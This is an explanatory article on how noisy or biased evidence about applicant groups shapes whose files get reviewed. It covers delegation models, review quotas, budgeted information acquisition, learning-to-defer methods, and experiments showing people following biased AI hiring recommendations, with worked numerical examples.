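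The theorem also assumes that the principal knows how noisy each group's files are. A principal who takes every reading at face value makes the opposite choice and reviews only group B. Group B has more of the very high readings, so a place filled from it seems to be worth 1.53, compared with 1.08 from group A. The principal would accept people with readings above 1.53. Their average quality would be 1.13 and each hire would take about seven reviews, so a place would really be worth only 0.41. Before predicting which group will be reviewed, the company should find out whether its reviewers discount for noise. Training them to do so could lead them to review group A instead of group B.

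Another assumption is that group B remains harder to read than group A even after review. If a work sample revealed everyone's quality exactly, at the same cost of 0.1, a place filled from either group would be worth 0.90 and the principal would have no reason to prefer either group.

The model simplifies real hiring in two ways. Its formulas don't remove anyone the committee takes in the first round from the remaining pool, which is reasonable only if the committee admits a small share. The professor also decides only once and learns nothing for next year, so the model leaves out the reason to explore that Li, Raymond and Bergman built into their algorithm.

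### The 2026 version

In January 2026 Fish, Sen and Ziani recast the paper as *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* The professor becomes a principal and the committee an agent, so the question applies to hiring and promotion as well as admissions. Delegating uses none of the principal's resources, but the agent selects on a signal that only correlates with what the principal wants. The new version compares delegation with direct selection by the principal on three measures: the principal's utility, the quality of the people selected, and fairness when the groups' signals differ in quality. It also adds biased signals and measures fairness by selection rates.

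Bias can redirect review as strongly as noise can. Suppose readings from group B are as precise as those from group A but half a point too low, and the principal doesn't know about the bias. A place filled from group B then seems worth 0.35 instead of 0.75, and the principal again reviews only group A. A principal who knows about the bias adds half a point to each group B reading, and the difference disappears. The 2025 paper suggested that individual reviewers might be fairer than a committee to applicants whose test scores understate their ability, such as people who could not afford test preparation. This requires reviewers who recognise that the scores are too low.

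Selection rates would reveal the exclusion in the 2025 theorem, since group B's rate in the review stage is zero, but they are less useful for detecting milder differences in review. Suppose the company has to hire 200 people from each group of 1,000. At five reviews per hire, it opens every file in group A, but it needs only 833 from group B. The selection rate is 20% in both groups, yet the company misses 19% of qualified people in group A and 43% in group B.

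### Evidence on whose files people open

In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), the economists Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues tested whether decision-makers give some groups' applications less attention. They sent fictitious applications to employers in the Czech Republic and Germany and to landlords in the Czech Republic, and recorded whether recipients opened further information about the applicant. Employers were less likely to open a résumé with a minority name, but landlords were more likely to look up an applicant with one.

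People seek information when it might change their decision. An employer rejects most applicants, so reading a file is useful if the applicant might be unusually good. A landlord accepts most applicants and reads files to catch the unusually bad ones. If both expect less from minority applicants, the employer has less reason to read their files and the landlord has more.

Suppose best estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups, but the decision-maker believes that average quality is 0 in the majority and −0.5 in the minority. The employer, who hires people above 1, gains an average of 0.04 from reading a majority file and 0.01 from reading a minority file. The landlord, who accepts people above −1, also gains an average of 0.04 from a majority file, but 0.13 from a minority file.

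Noise, by contrast, affects the employer and the landlord in the same way. If the two groups have the same average, but estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89 in group A and 0.71 in group B, reading is worth about 0.06 in group A and 0.03 in group B to both of them. The landlords' behaviour therefore looks more like a response to low expectations than to noisy files. The experiments support the broader idea that decision-makers choose whom to review, but they do not directly test the 2025 theorem. Fictitious applicants also have no true quality, so the experiments cannot show how many qualified people the employers missed.

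Whom a company reviews depends as much on the share of applicants its screener accepts by default as on the group's average. A lender that approves most applications may review group B more often because it is looking for reasons to refuse. Extra reviews of group B in the lender's log would then be weak evidence that it was approving good applicants whom the screener would have rejected.

### Attention that shapes the applicants

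In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), Echenique and Li let the workers respond to the reviewer. Workers decide whether to make a costly investment that raises their chance of being productive, and an employer then chooses one worker to promote. The employer decides how much to learn about each worker, but attention is costly.

Suppose promotion is worth 10 to a worker and training costs 2. If the employer examines the worker's record closely, training raises the chance of promotion from 10% to 50%, a gain worth 4, so the worker trains. If the employer only skims the record, training raises the chance from 10% to 20%, a gain worth 1, so the worker does not train. An employer who expects only group A to train will closely examine only group A's records, and so only group A will train, as the employer expected.

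The groups in this model start out identical, so the difference in signal quality results from the employer's attention. Echenique and Li give conditions under which such an outcome exists and is the one the employer likes best. The employer then has no reason to shift attention to group B, even if it understands the effects of its neglect.

This mechanism applies to skills that people can still change before the decision. It describes the company's first round of applicants poorly, because they finished their studies before anyone opened a file. It may matter in later years if people who trained abroad learn that extra certificates make no difference because nobody reads them.

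### Changing the incentive

An organisation that wants the principal to review group B's files can require those reviews or pay for them. The principal will treat the files differently depending on whether a rule targets hires or reviews.

A hiring quota reserves places for group B. The principal fills them as cheaply as it can, so it opens 4.2 files for each hire and accepts anyone whose estimate is above 0.50. The 2025 paper warns about this outcome. The quota gives group B candidates a chance they would not otherwise have, but those hired are weaker on average than the hires from group A, which may reinforce the belief that group B is less able. A bonus of 0.25 for each group B hire makes the principal indifferent between the groups, so it applies the same standard to both.

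A review quota requires the principal to open a set number of files. The Rooney rule, which American football introduced for hiring coaches and many companies have copied, is a small quota that requires employers to interview at least one candidate from the under-represented group. The principal can still give the place to someone else, so it accepts a person from group B only if the estimate is above 0.75, the value of a place filled from group A. A subsidy that cuts the cost of reviewing group B from 0.1 to 0.052 leads to the same standard.

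| | Group A | Group B with a hiring quota or bonus | Group B with a review quota or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate accepted | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reviews per hire | 5.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Average quality of hires | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| False negative rate among people reviewed | 19% | 32% | 50% |
| False positive rate among people reviewed | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Cost of the quota or payment per group B hire | | 0.25 | 0.33 |

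Under review quotas, the principal hires better people from group B but rejects more of the qualified people whose files it opens. Hiring quotas lead to fewer of these rejections but more bad hires. Neither quota lowers group B's false negative rate to group A's 19%, because the evidence about group B is as noisy as before. A company that cares mainly about false negatives might prefer the hiring quota, while one worried about how the new hires will perform, or how colleagues will see them, has a reason to prefer the review quota.

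The quality a company appears to lose by using a quota also depends on how it measures quality. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) models hiring as a costly search in which inspection produces signals biased against a minority. It measures the effect of equal selection rates both with those signals, as a short-term measure, and with applicants' true values, as a long-term measure. If a company judges its quota by interview scores that are half a point too low for group B, it will underestimate its group B hires and overestimate any loss of quality from the quota.

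The company could also stop reviewers from choosing files by group. Suppose they receive files in random order, with equal numbers from each group, and learn an applicant's group only after opening the file. Reviewers then accept 24% of group A and 19% of group B, so group B gets about 44% of the places. A filled place is worth about 0.63 to the principal, 0.12 less than if reviewers saw only group A. Reviewers can still allow for noise when they judge a file, which they could not do if group membership were removed from the data. The arrangement works only if reviewers cannot skip files or guess the group before opening them.

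Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies how to limit a reviewer's discretion. A firm has a test result for every applicant and a manager who adds softer information, such as an impression from an interview, but who may be biased. The firm loses good people who test badly if it ignores the manager, but letting the manager decide freely brings in the manager's bias as well as the extra information. The best rule falls between these extremes and limits the share of applicants the manager may accept at each test result. In some cases the firm can simply set a minimum average test score for accepted applicants. With a minimum of 70, for example, the manager could accept someone who scored 60 by also accepting someone who scored 80.

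Such a rule needs care when the test is less reliable for one group. Able people from group B are more likely than equally able people from group A to score very low, and for each one the manager accepts, someone with a higher score has to bring the average back up. The rule also covers only acceptances, so the manager could meet the minimum without opening any files from group B. The company would therefore still need a review quota, a subsidy or a random queue.

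Regulators outside the company have less information. Martellini and Menzio (2023), in *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, model a private firm that is biased against one group and repeatedly chooses among applicants under rules set by an unbiased labour authority. The firm in the 2025 theorem has no such bias, but its hires could look the same. In the worked example, group B's noise lowers the value of a place by 0.25. A biased firm that read both groups equally well but valued each hire from group B at 0.25 less would have the same preference for group A. Better evidence about group B would remove the unbiased firm's reason for avoiding the group but would not reduce the biased firm's dislike of it.

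## Assigning a limited number of reviews to narrow the error gap

A principal that chooses freely may review only the group it finds easier to assess. Suppose the hiring company instead commits to a rule and has staff time for 200 reviews. Its screener misses 20% of qualified people in group A and 40% in group B. The choice of which 200 files to review mostly determines how much of that 20-point gap the company closes.

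Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people they see in each group. This section's calculations for the company are illustrations that use these assumed rates, not results from a published study.

### Spending 200 reviews

The screener rejected 800 people in each group, including 40 qualified people in group A and 80 in group B. If reviewers open 100 of these files at random from each group, they find about 5 qualified people in group A and accept 4 of them. In group B they find about 10 and accept 8. That leaves 36 missed people in group A (18% of its 200 qualified people) and 72 in group B (36% of its 200), so the gap narrows only from 20 points to 18.

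If all 200 reviews go to randomly chosen rejected people in group A, reviewers find 10 qualified people and accept 8. Group A's false negative rate falls to 32/200, or 16%, and the gap grows to 24 points. If all 200 go to group B instead, reviewers find 20 qualified people and accept 16, which cuts group B's rate to 64/200, or 32%, and the gap to 12 points.

Random selection wastes most of the reviews, because nine in ten of group B's rejects are unqualified. Suppose reviewers instead check the group's 200 highest-scoring rejects, and these include half of its 80 missed applicants. Reviewers then accept 32 of those 40. That leaves 48 missed applicants, so group B's false negative rate is 24% and the gap between groups is 4 points.

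These reviews also add false positives. Of the 200 random rejects from group B, 180 are unqualified, and reviewers accept 18 of them. This brings group B's false positives to 98 among 800 unqualified applicants, raising the rate from 10% to 12.25%. To lower that rate, the company could instead review the 200 people it accepted from group B, of whom 120 are qualified and 80 are not. Reviewers would keep only 8 of the unqualified people, cutting the false positive rate to 1%, but they would also turn away 24 qualified people, bringing false negatives to 104, or 52% of group B's qualified applicants.

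One compromise is to review 100 people on each side of group B's cut-off. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring people rejected include 25 who are qualified, and the 100 lowest-scoring people accepted include 45. Below the cut-off, reviewers accept 20 qualified people and 7.5 unqualified ones on average. Above it, they reject 9 qualified people and 49.5 unqualified ones on average. Reviewing both sides is the only option in the table that lowers both of group B's error rates.

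| Files reviewed | False negatives: A | False negatives: B | Gap in false negatives | False positives: A | False positives: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 5% | 10% |
| 100 random rejects from each group | 18% | 36% | 18 points | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| 200 random rejects from A | 16% | 40% | 24 points | 7.4% | 10% |
| 200 random rejects from B | 20% | 32% | 12 points | 5% | 12.25% |
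| B's 200 highest-scoring rejects | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 5% | 12% |
| All 200 people accepted from B | 20% | 52% | 32 points | 5% | 1% |
| 100 on each side of B's cut-off | 20% | 34.5% | 14.5 points | 5% | 4.75% |

The 4-point result depends on how well the score ranks rejected applicants. If group B's scores were so noisy that high-scoring rejects were no more likely to be qualified than low-scoring ones, reviewing the top scorers would work no better than reviewing rejects at random, and the gap would be 12 points. A noisy signal therefore gives the company more mistakes to correct but makes them harder to find. Reviewing the top 200 rejects also adds 48 people to the company's 400 recruits. If the company has only 400 places, it has to raise the cut-off somewhere and will miss other qualified people.

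### When a review is worth its cost

A review is useful only if it might change the decision. Suppose a qualified recruit is worth 2 to the company and an unqualified one costs it 1, so it accepts anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being qualified. If *p* is that chance, the average gain from a review, before paying for staff time, is

gain from reviewing a rejected applicant = 2 × 0.8p − 0.1 × (1 − p)

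gain from reviewing an accepted applicant = 0.9 × (1 − p) − 2 × 0.2p

Both formulas give the largest possible gain, about 0.47, when *p* is one third. The gain shrinks as *p* moves away from the cut-off. Because reviewers make mistakes too, it eventually becomes a loss for rejects with less than about a 6% chance of being qualified and for accepted applicants with more than about a 69% chance. Rejects from group A have a 5% chance on average, so reviewing them at random leaves the company slightly worse off.

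Reviewing group B's top 200 rejects gains the company 48 in total and leaves a 4-point gap in false negatives. Reviewing 100 people on each side of the cut-off gains 64 but leaves a 14.5-point gap. Even a company willing to use all its reviews on group B therefore needs to decide how much gain it will give up to narrow the gap.

Which files are best to review depends on how much a review can change the estimate, as well as on how close the estimate is to the cut-off. In the earlier example, reliability is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the company accepts anyone with an estimated quality above 1. Once the score is known, true quality still varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.45 in group A and 0.71 in group B. If a work sample revealed true quality exactly, reviewing someone at the cut-off would gain an average of 0.18 points of quality in group A and 0.28 in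 group B. For someone half a point below the cut-off, the average gain would be 0.03 in group A and 0.10 in group B. The company should therefore review group B over a wider range of scores, unless its reviewers can learn nothing new about that group.

### Choosing whom to screen with a budget

Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, turn this reasoning into a method for a lender with a fixed budget. Before deciding who gets a loan, the lender can pay to find out more about some applicants, such as whether they pay their phone and electricity bills. The same budget covers checks and loans, so spending more on checks leaves less to lend.

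Their example has 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. A loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. Checking them would reveal nothing more. The other eight have no formal credit history, and a loan to one of them is worth $500 on average. A check would show whether the loan is worth $1,000 or nothing, which are equally likely.

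Without checks, the lender gives all five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total value of 5 × $750 = $3,750. If it instead spends $400 to check the other eight, it expects to find four good borrowers. Lending to those four uses the remaining $1,600 of the budget and produces a total value of 4 × $1,000 = $4,000.

The gain is sensitive to the cost of checking. Checking one person and lending if the result is good costs $50 plus half of $400, or $250 on average, and produces $500. That is $2.00 of value per dollar spent, compared with about $1.88 for a loan to someone with a credit history. If a check cost more than about $67, the lender would do better not to check anyone. Under the better policy, the five people with credit histories get no loans, so good borrowers from the badly measured group replace those already accepted. The policy meets the budget only on average, since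 the lender may find more or fewer than four good borrowers.

For larger problems, Cai and colleagues prove that the lender can do no better than to set a threshold for each group and lend to everyone whose estimated value is above it after any checks. With the thresholds fixed, the lender needs four numbers for each applicant:

- μ, the estimated value of a loan before a check
- q, the chance that a check would put the estimate above the threshold
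- e, the average value of the loan if it did
- o, which is 1 if the applicant would get a loan without a check and 0 if not

The lender then chooses *p*, the probability of checking each applicant, to maximise

total value = sum of [p × q × e + (1 − p) × o × μ]

subject to

sum of [p × (cost of check + q × cost of loan) + (1 − p) × o × cost of loan] ≤ budget

This is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly because the objective and the limits are weighted sums. The lender solves it for many combinations of thresholds and keeps the best result. The lender has to know in advance how much checks tend to change its estimates, which it can learn by checking a small random sample of applicants.

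The lender can also require a minimum total value for loans to a particular group. Cai and colleagues prefer this to equal error rates because forcing error rates to match can hurt the group it is meant to help. But with the thresholds fixed, the expected number of qualified people missed in each group is a weighted sum too, so the hiring company could add a limit on that number for group B to the same programme.

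Cai and colleagues also tried the method on the German Credit Dataset, which covers 1,000 people, 700 of them creditworthy. Their targeted group was the 28% who did not own their home. They assumed the lender had full information about everyone else for free, but knew only that 60% of the targeted group was creditworthy unless it paid $100 to check a person. A repaid loan was worth $1,000, a default cost $200, and each loan used $1,000 of a $150,000 budget. When at least $50,000 of value had to come from loans to the targeted group, the best policy produced $102,000 in total without checks and $119,000 with them, an increase of 17%.

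Checks can reduce the number of loans needed to reach $50,000 by identifying people who are more likely to repay. An unchecked loan to the targeted group is worth 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $200 = $520 on average, so reaching that total takes about 96 loans, nearly two thirds of the budget. If checks identified people with a 90% chance of repaying, each loan would be worth $880 on average, and 57 loans would be enough.

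The experiment shows that checks can be worth paying for under these assumptions. It does not measure how much the checks would help in a real bank, because the researchers created the information gap by hiding data about one group. They also measured total value rather than error rates, and their lender maximises social welfare, which a private company may not do.

### Better information or a lower pass mark

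The company could also narrow the gap without any reviews by lowering group B's pass mark. If it accepted the 200 highest-scoring people it had rejected from group B, it would gain 40 qualified people, and group B's false negative rate would fall to 20%, the same as group A's. But it would also accept 160 more unqualified people, raising group B's false positive rate to 30%. Reviewing the same 200 people would leave a 4-point gap between the groups' false negative rates, but group B's false positive rate would be only 12%.

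Reich compares affirmative action, which lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, with "affirmative information", which collects more data about that group. In the earlier example of two groups with different average abilities, a lender with a cut-off of 1 approves about 29% of creditworthy people in the higher-average group and 9% in the lower-average group. Increasing the lower-average group's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises its 9% to about 23%, with the same cut-off for everyone.

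Reich tested the idea on the Census survey of bill payments described earlier. For affirmative information, Reich gave the model many more survey answers about the less-educated group, including answers on food security, family structure and use of social programmes, which reduced the model's mean squared error for that group from 0.098 to 0.092. For affirmative action, Reich kept the original scores and lowered the group's cut-off until creditworthy people in both groups had the same approval rate.

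At any given cut-off, affirmative action did more to raise approvals of creditworthy people in the less-educated group, but a smaller share of borrowers repaid. A lender that loses money this way has a reason to become stricter with everyone. Reich therefore let the lender choose new cut-offs to maximise

profit = good loans − k × bad loans

where *k* is the cost of a bad loan relative to the gain from a good one. After this adjustment, affirmative action raised approvals of creditworthy people only modestly in the less-educated group and lowered them in the other. Affirmative information left the more-educated group almost unaffected, and for all but the lowest values of *k* it raised the less-educated group's approvals by more than affirmative action did. When *k* reached about 45, which means that a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is about 98%, the lender under affirmative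 action stopped lending altogether.

These profits exclude the cost of collecting the data. Reich also warns that better information may help less when the cut-off is well below the average, because more precise estimates are more spread out, so more people fall below the cut-off.

### Group, closeness or uncertainty

The company can choose which files to review by group membership, by closeness to the cut-off or by how uncertain the screener is. In the running example, choosing by group alone cuts the gap to 12 points, and considering closeness as well cuts it to 4. Choosing by group raises legal questions that the other methods may avoid.

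*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) offers further evidence that group membership is a crude guide to which decisions to review. Barach's method changes an applicant's protected characteristics, and close proxies for them, to those of the advantaged group, then runs the scorer again. An applicant counts as harmed if the scorer rejects them before the change but accepts them after it. The test used a standard dataset of census records, with high income standing in for success in hiring. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of the harmed applicants, while selecting the same number by group membership found 6%.

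This comparison favours Barach's method, because the same rescoring defines who was harmed and chooses whom to review. Like a name-swap audit, the method can also miss mistakes that come from the rest of the file, such as a foreign transcript. A more widely applicable result from Barach is that ranking applicants by the share of their score that came from protected characteristics did worse than chance at finding the decisions that would change. The ranking ignored the cut-off, so it flagged people whom the scorer would have rejected anyway.

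Ranking applicants by uncertainty can lead to a similar mistake. A common measure is entropy, which is highest when the chance of being qualified is 50% and falls equally on either side, so a group B applicant with a 75% chance gets the same score as one with a 25% chance. But the company has accepted the first and rejected the second. By the formulas above, reviewing the first loses 0.08 on average, while reviewing the second gains 0.33.

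Entropy also can't separate epistemic uncertainty, which a work sample could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from events nobody can foresee. The company therefore needs to review a test sample of files to learn which ones reviewers can clarify.

### When the model chooses what to pass on

A model can automatically pass its least confident decisions to a person. Computer scientists call this selective classification, and the share of cases the model decides itself is its coverage. The idea dates from the 1950s. The method works well if the model's confidence is usually low when it is wrong, but a model can be wrong with high confidence about members of a group it assesses less accurately.

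Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They defined each group by a combination of the right answer and a misleading clue, such as chest X-rays that show fluid around the lung but no chest tube. Doctors often treat this fluid with a tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

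Jones and colleagues found that as a model passed on more of its uncertain cases, its average accuracy on the rest rose. The group with the lowest accuracy gained less, and on one dataset its accuracy fell. On MultiNLI, a language test, cutting the share of cases the model decided from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Results were better with a training method that first made accuracy similar across groups. Passing on uncertain cases then helped every group, but the method requires data on people's groups during training.

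These figures describe only the decisions the model kept, but the gap in final decisions also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers who were right 90% of the time decided half of the cases in each of those two groups, overall accuracy would be 82.5% and 92.5%, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 10. An organisation that reports only the accuracy of its automated decisions could therefore miss an improvement or hide its reviewers' errors.

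Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, had already proposed that a model should consider who will decide the cases it passes on. Older methods charged the model a fixed penalty for each one. In learning to defer, the model compares its own expected error with the reviewer's:

total loss = model's errors on cases it keeps + reviewer's errors on cases it defers + a cost for each deferral

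The two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Otherwise, leaving an uncertain case to the model may be better. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at it, sending the doctor these cases adds errors.

The experiments tested the method on the COMPAS data and on health insurance records, using simulated reviewers. One test made the reviewers unreliable for one group by reversing 30% of their decisions about it. The model learned to defer fewer of that group's cases, and the combined system was more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. But the simulated reviewers had a large advantage over real ones. In the COMPAS test, they knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which is part of what the model was trying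 to predict. Real reviewers wouldn't know this, so the experiments show how deferral adapts to a reviewer but not how much real reviewers would improve the results.

Deferral that maximises overall accuracy can also widen an error gap. Suppose the company's reviewers read group A's files as well as before but accept 40% of group B's qualified applicants and 30% of its unqualified ones. Reviewing group B's top 200 rejects would then yield 16 qualified recruits and 48 unqualified ones, a net loss of 16 at the values used above. If group A's top 200 rejects include half of its 40 missed qualified applicants, reviewing them yields 16 qualified recruits and 18 unqualified ones, a net gain of 14. A model that deferred cases to maximise net gain would send the reviewers to group A, cutting its false negative rate to 12% and widening the gap to 28 points. Training the reviewers to read foreign transcripts,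 or hiring people who can, would help group B more than a better deferral rule.

Madras and colleagues allow for this by adding a penalty when false positive and false negative rates differ between groups. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) instead sets explicit limits on these differences. The limits apply to the final decisions, whether the model or the reviewer made them, and the company should measure its gap on final decisions too.

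### Deferral research since 2025

Recent systems try to use group information without asking for it at each decision. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, train a separate model for each patient group. Another model uses each new image to set the weight given to each group's model and to determine whether to involve a doctor. The system uses group labels only in training, whereas the 2017 method also needed them for new cases. Zhang and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and doctors' time than methods that handle fairness and deferral separately. This may not carry over to hiring, where reviewers more often need evidence from outside the file than a second look at it.

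Other new methods leave users to ensure fairness themselves. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) sets no limits on differences between groups, and warns that the pattern of deferrals could reveal demographic information. For example, if a lender defers mostly one group's applications, anyone who learns that an application is under review can guess the applicant's group.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that confidence-based rules abstain more often on small subgroups, about which the model has little data. Its alternative uses evidence from the larger groups those people belong to, and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent prediction. This spares people in small groups extra reviews. The method would not suit the company if the larger group's records are a poor guide to applicants who trained abroad, because the screener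 would then decide the cases that most need a second look instead of sending them for review.

Deferral can also change how well reviewers work. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer diagnosis made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. Reviewers therefore get a different mix of cases than the model does.

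Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix matters by asking 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. After giving the same answer many times in a row, participants seemed to doubt themselves and switch to the wrong answer. Hiring reviewers could face a similar problem, although the study compared types of image rather than demographic groups and its participants were not experts. Four in five of group B's top 200 rejects are unqualified. If long runs of rejections led reviewers to accept 20% of the unqualified people instead of 10%, group B's false positive rate would be 14% instead of 12%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. The company could also make the queue more balanced by adding files from just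 above the cut-off.

### Whether reviewers should see the score

The company also has to decide what to show the reviewer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a person makes every final decision. Under selective abstention, the system hides the prediction if its entropy is above a set level, and the person decides alone. Under selective friction, the person always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag when it is uncertain.

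Abstention and friction both apply the same threshold to everyone, yet they can affect groups differently. A lender's model is likely to be less certain about people with thin credit files. Under abstention, these people depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement and wait longer for a decision, while others get a quicker, more consistent process. Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction, partly because it keeps everyone in the same process and partly because even an uncertain prediction contains some information.

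Adding friction creates a risk that loan officers will treat the flag as a reason to refuse. Suppose the system flags 30% of recommended approvals in group B and 10% in group A, and officers refuse one in five of the flagged applicants. Group B then loses 6% of its recommended approvals and group A loses 2%, even if the flag was meant to protect group B.

Reviewers who see the score may also copy it, and they would then correct few of the screener's mistakes. Sargeant and colleagues rely on legal analysis and hypothetical cases, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether friction improves decisions in practice. The company could find out by randomly showing the score to some reviewers and hiding it from others, then comparing how many qualified people from each group the two sets of reviewers accept.

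### The cost of waiting

A review takes time, so the people under review wait longer for a decision. Suppose the company's staff can review 20 files a day, so that 200 files take 10 working days. If everyone else gets a decision immediately, the people under review wait five or six working days longer on average. If all the reviewed files come from group B, only people in group B face this delay.

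Without a review, people whom the screener rejected would be refused immediately. Of the 40 qualified people among group B's top 200 rejects, 32 get an offer after a delay and 8 are refused again after waiting. Reviewing people whom the screener accepted is harder to justify to them. All 120 qualified people accepted from group B would have had an immediate offer, but review makes them wait, and 24 of them lose the job.

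Delay can also undo part of the improvement. If 4 of the 32 qualified people whom the reviewers rescue take another job while they wait, the company fails to hire 52 of group B's 200 qualified applicants (26%) instead of 48 (24%). An audit that records only the reviewers' decisions would count those four people as successes.

Making applicants ask for a review shifts still more of the burden to them. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) studies the steps people must take to reverse an unfavourable decision, and points out that a group that is refused more often bears this burden more often, even if each attempt is equally hard for everyone. If every qualified applicant whom the company's screener rejected spent five hours on an appeal, group A would spend 200 hours in total and group B would spend 400. People with less time or money might not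 appeal, so the reviewers could miss many of the qualified applicants the screener rejected.

An organisation can also use delay deliberately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution cites uncertainty to defer decisions about people it would prefer not to serve. A review with no deadline can have the same effect as a refusal, without appearing in the false negative rate. The company can guard against this by setting a deadline, recording waiting times for each group and counting anyone still waiting after the deadline as rejected. It could also announce all decisions on the same day, so that people under review wait no longer than anyone else, but everyone would then have to wait for the slowest reviews.

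## Testing whether reviewers correct the screener's errors

The calculations for the company's 200 reviews assumed that reviewers accept 80% of the qualified people they see, whatever the screener decided. Real reviewers may do much worse. Review reliably narrows the error gap only if reviewers have evidence the screener lacks, overrule the screener when it is wrong, and do this at least as well for group B as for group A. Many employers already rely on human review. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it.

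In the earlier calculation, reviewers checked 200 random rejects from group B and accepted 16 of the 20 qualified people among them, which cut the gap in false negative rates from 20 points to 12. Now suppose reviewers judge only one in four files for themselves and copy the screener's decision on the rest. They accept 4 of the 20 qualified people, and the gap falls only to 18 points. That is a quarter of the earlier reduction, though the company pays for the same number of reviews.

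| Reviewers of 200 random B rejects | Qualified people accepted (of 20) | Unqualified people accepted (of 180) | Share of decisions overridden | False negatives: B | False positives: B | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every file themselves | 16 | 18 | 17% | 32% | 12.25% | 12 points |
| Copy the screener three times in four | 4 | 4.5 | 4% | 38% | 10.6% | 18 points |
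| Override 17% of decisions at random | 3.4 | 30.6 | 17% | 38.3% | 13.8% | 18.3 points |

A low override rate is a warning sign, but a high rate doesn't show that reviewers are correcting the screener's errors. Reviewers who override at random change as many decisions as careful reviewers do, and they help group B even less than reviewers who mostly copy the screener. To distinguish random overrides from careful ones, the company has to know which overrides were right.

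It also has to know this for each group. If reviewers open 100 random rejects from each group, they see 5 qualified people in group A and 10 in group B. If they accept 80% of the qualified people in group A but only 20% in group B, the false negative rates become 18% and 39%, and the gap grows to 21 points. In this example, the gap widens only when the acceptance rate for qualified people in group B is less than half the rate in group A, because group B's rejects include twice as many qualified people. Equal skill is therefore enough to keep the gap from widening, but it isn't necessary.

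### People who follow biased advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist a discriminatory system. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers or had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

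About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic AI replaced the preference for women with one for men and pushed choices against Italians. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this partial reliance was enough to carry the bias into their decisions.

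The experiment measured whom people chose, not how often they were wrong. People who followed the generic AI discriminated, but they didn't necessarily make more mistakes. The generic model predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one in the researchers' data (91% accuracy against 85% in the hiring task), and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had.

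In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much closer imitation. They analysed 1,526 résumé-screening decisions by 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. The four qualified résumés were about equally good, so picking three people usually meant favouring one group.

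For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the AI favoured white candidates in 74% of cases, a level of bias that the researchers took from tests of real language models. Participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still shifted towards them in some conditions.

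This again measures selection rather than error. The four candidates were equally good, so copying the AI settled a tie under time pressure without lowering the quality of the choice. People might resist more if they could see that the AI was mistaken. But the company's reviewers may often face such ties in group B. If they cannot read a foreign transcript, strong and weak applicants look alike to them, and only the screener's decision separates one file from another.

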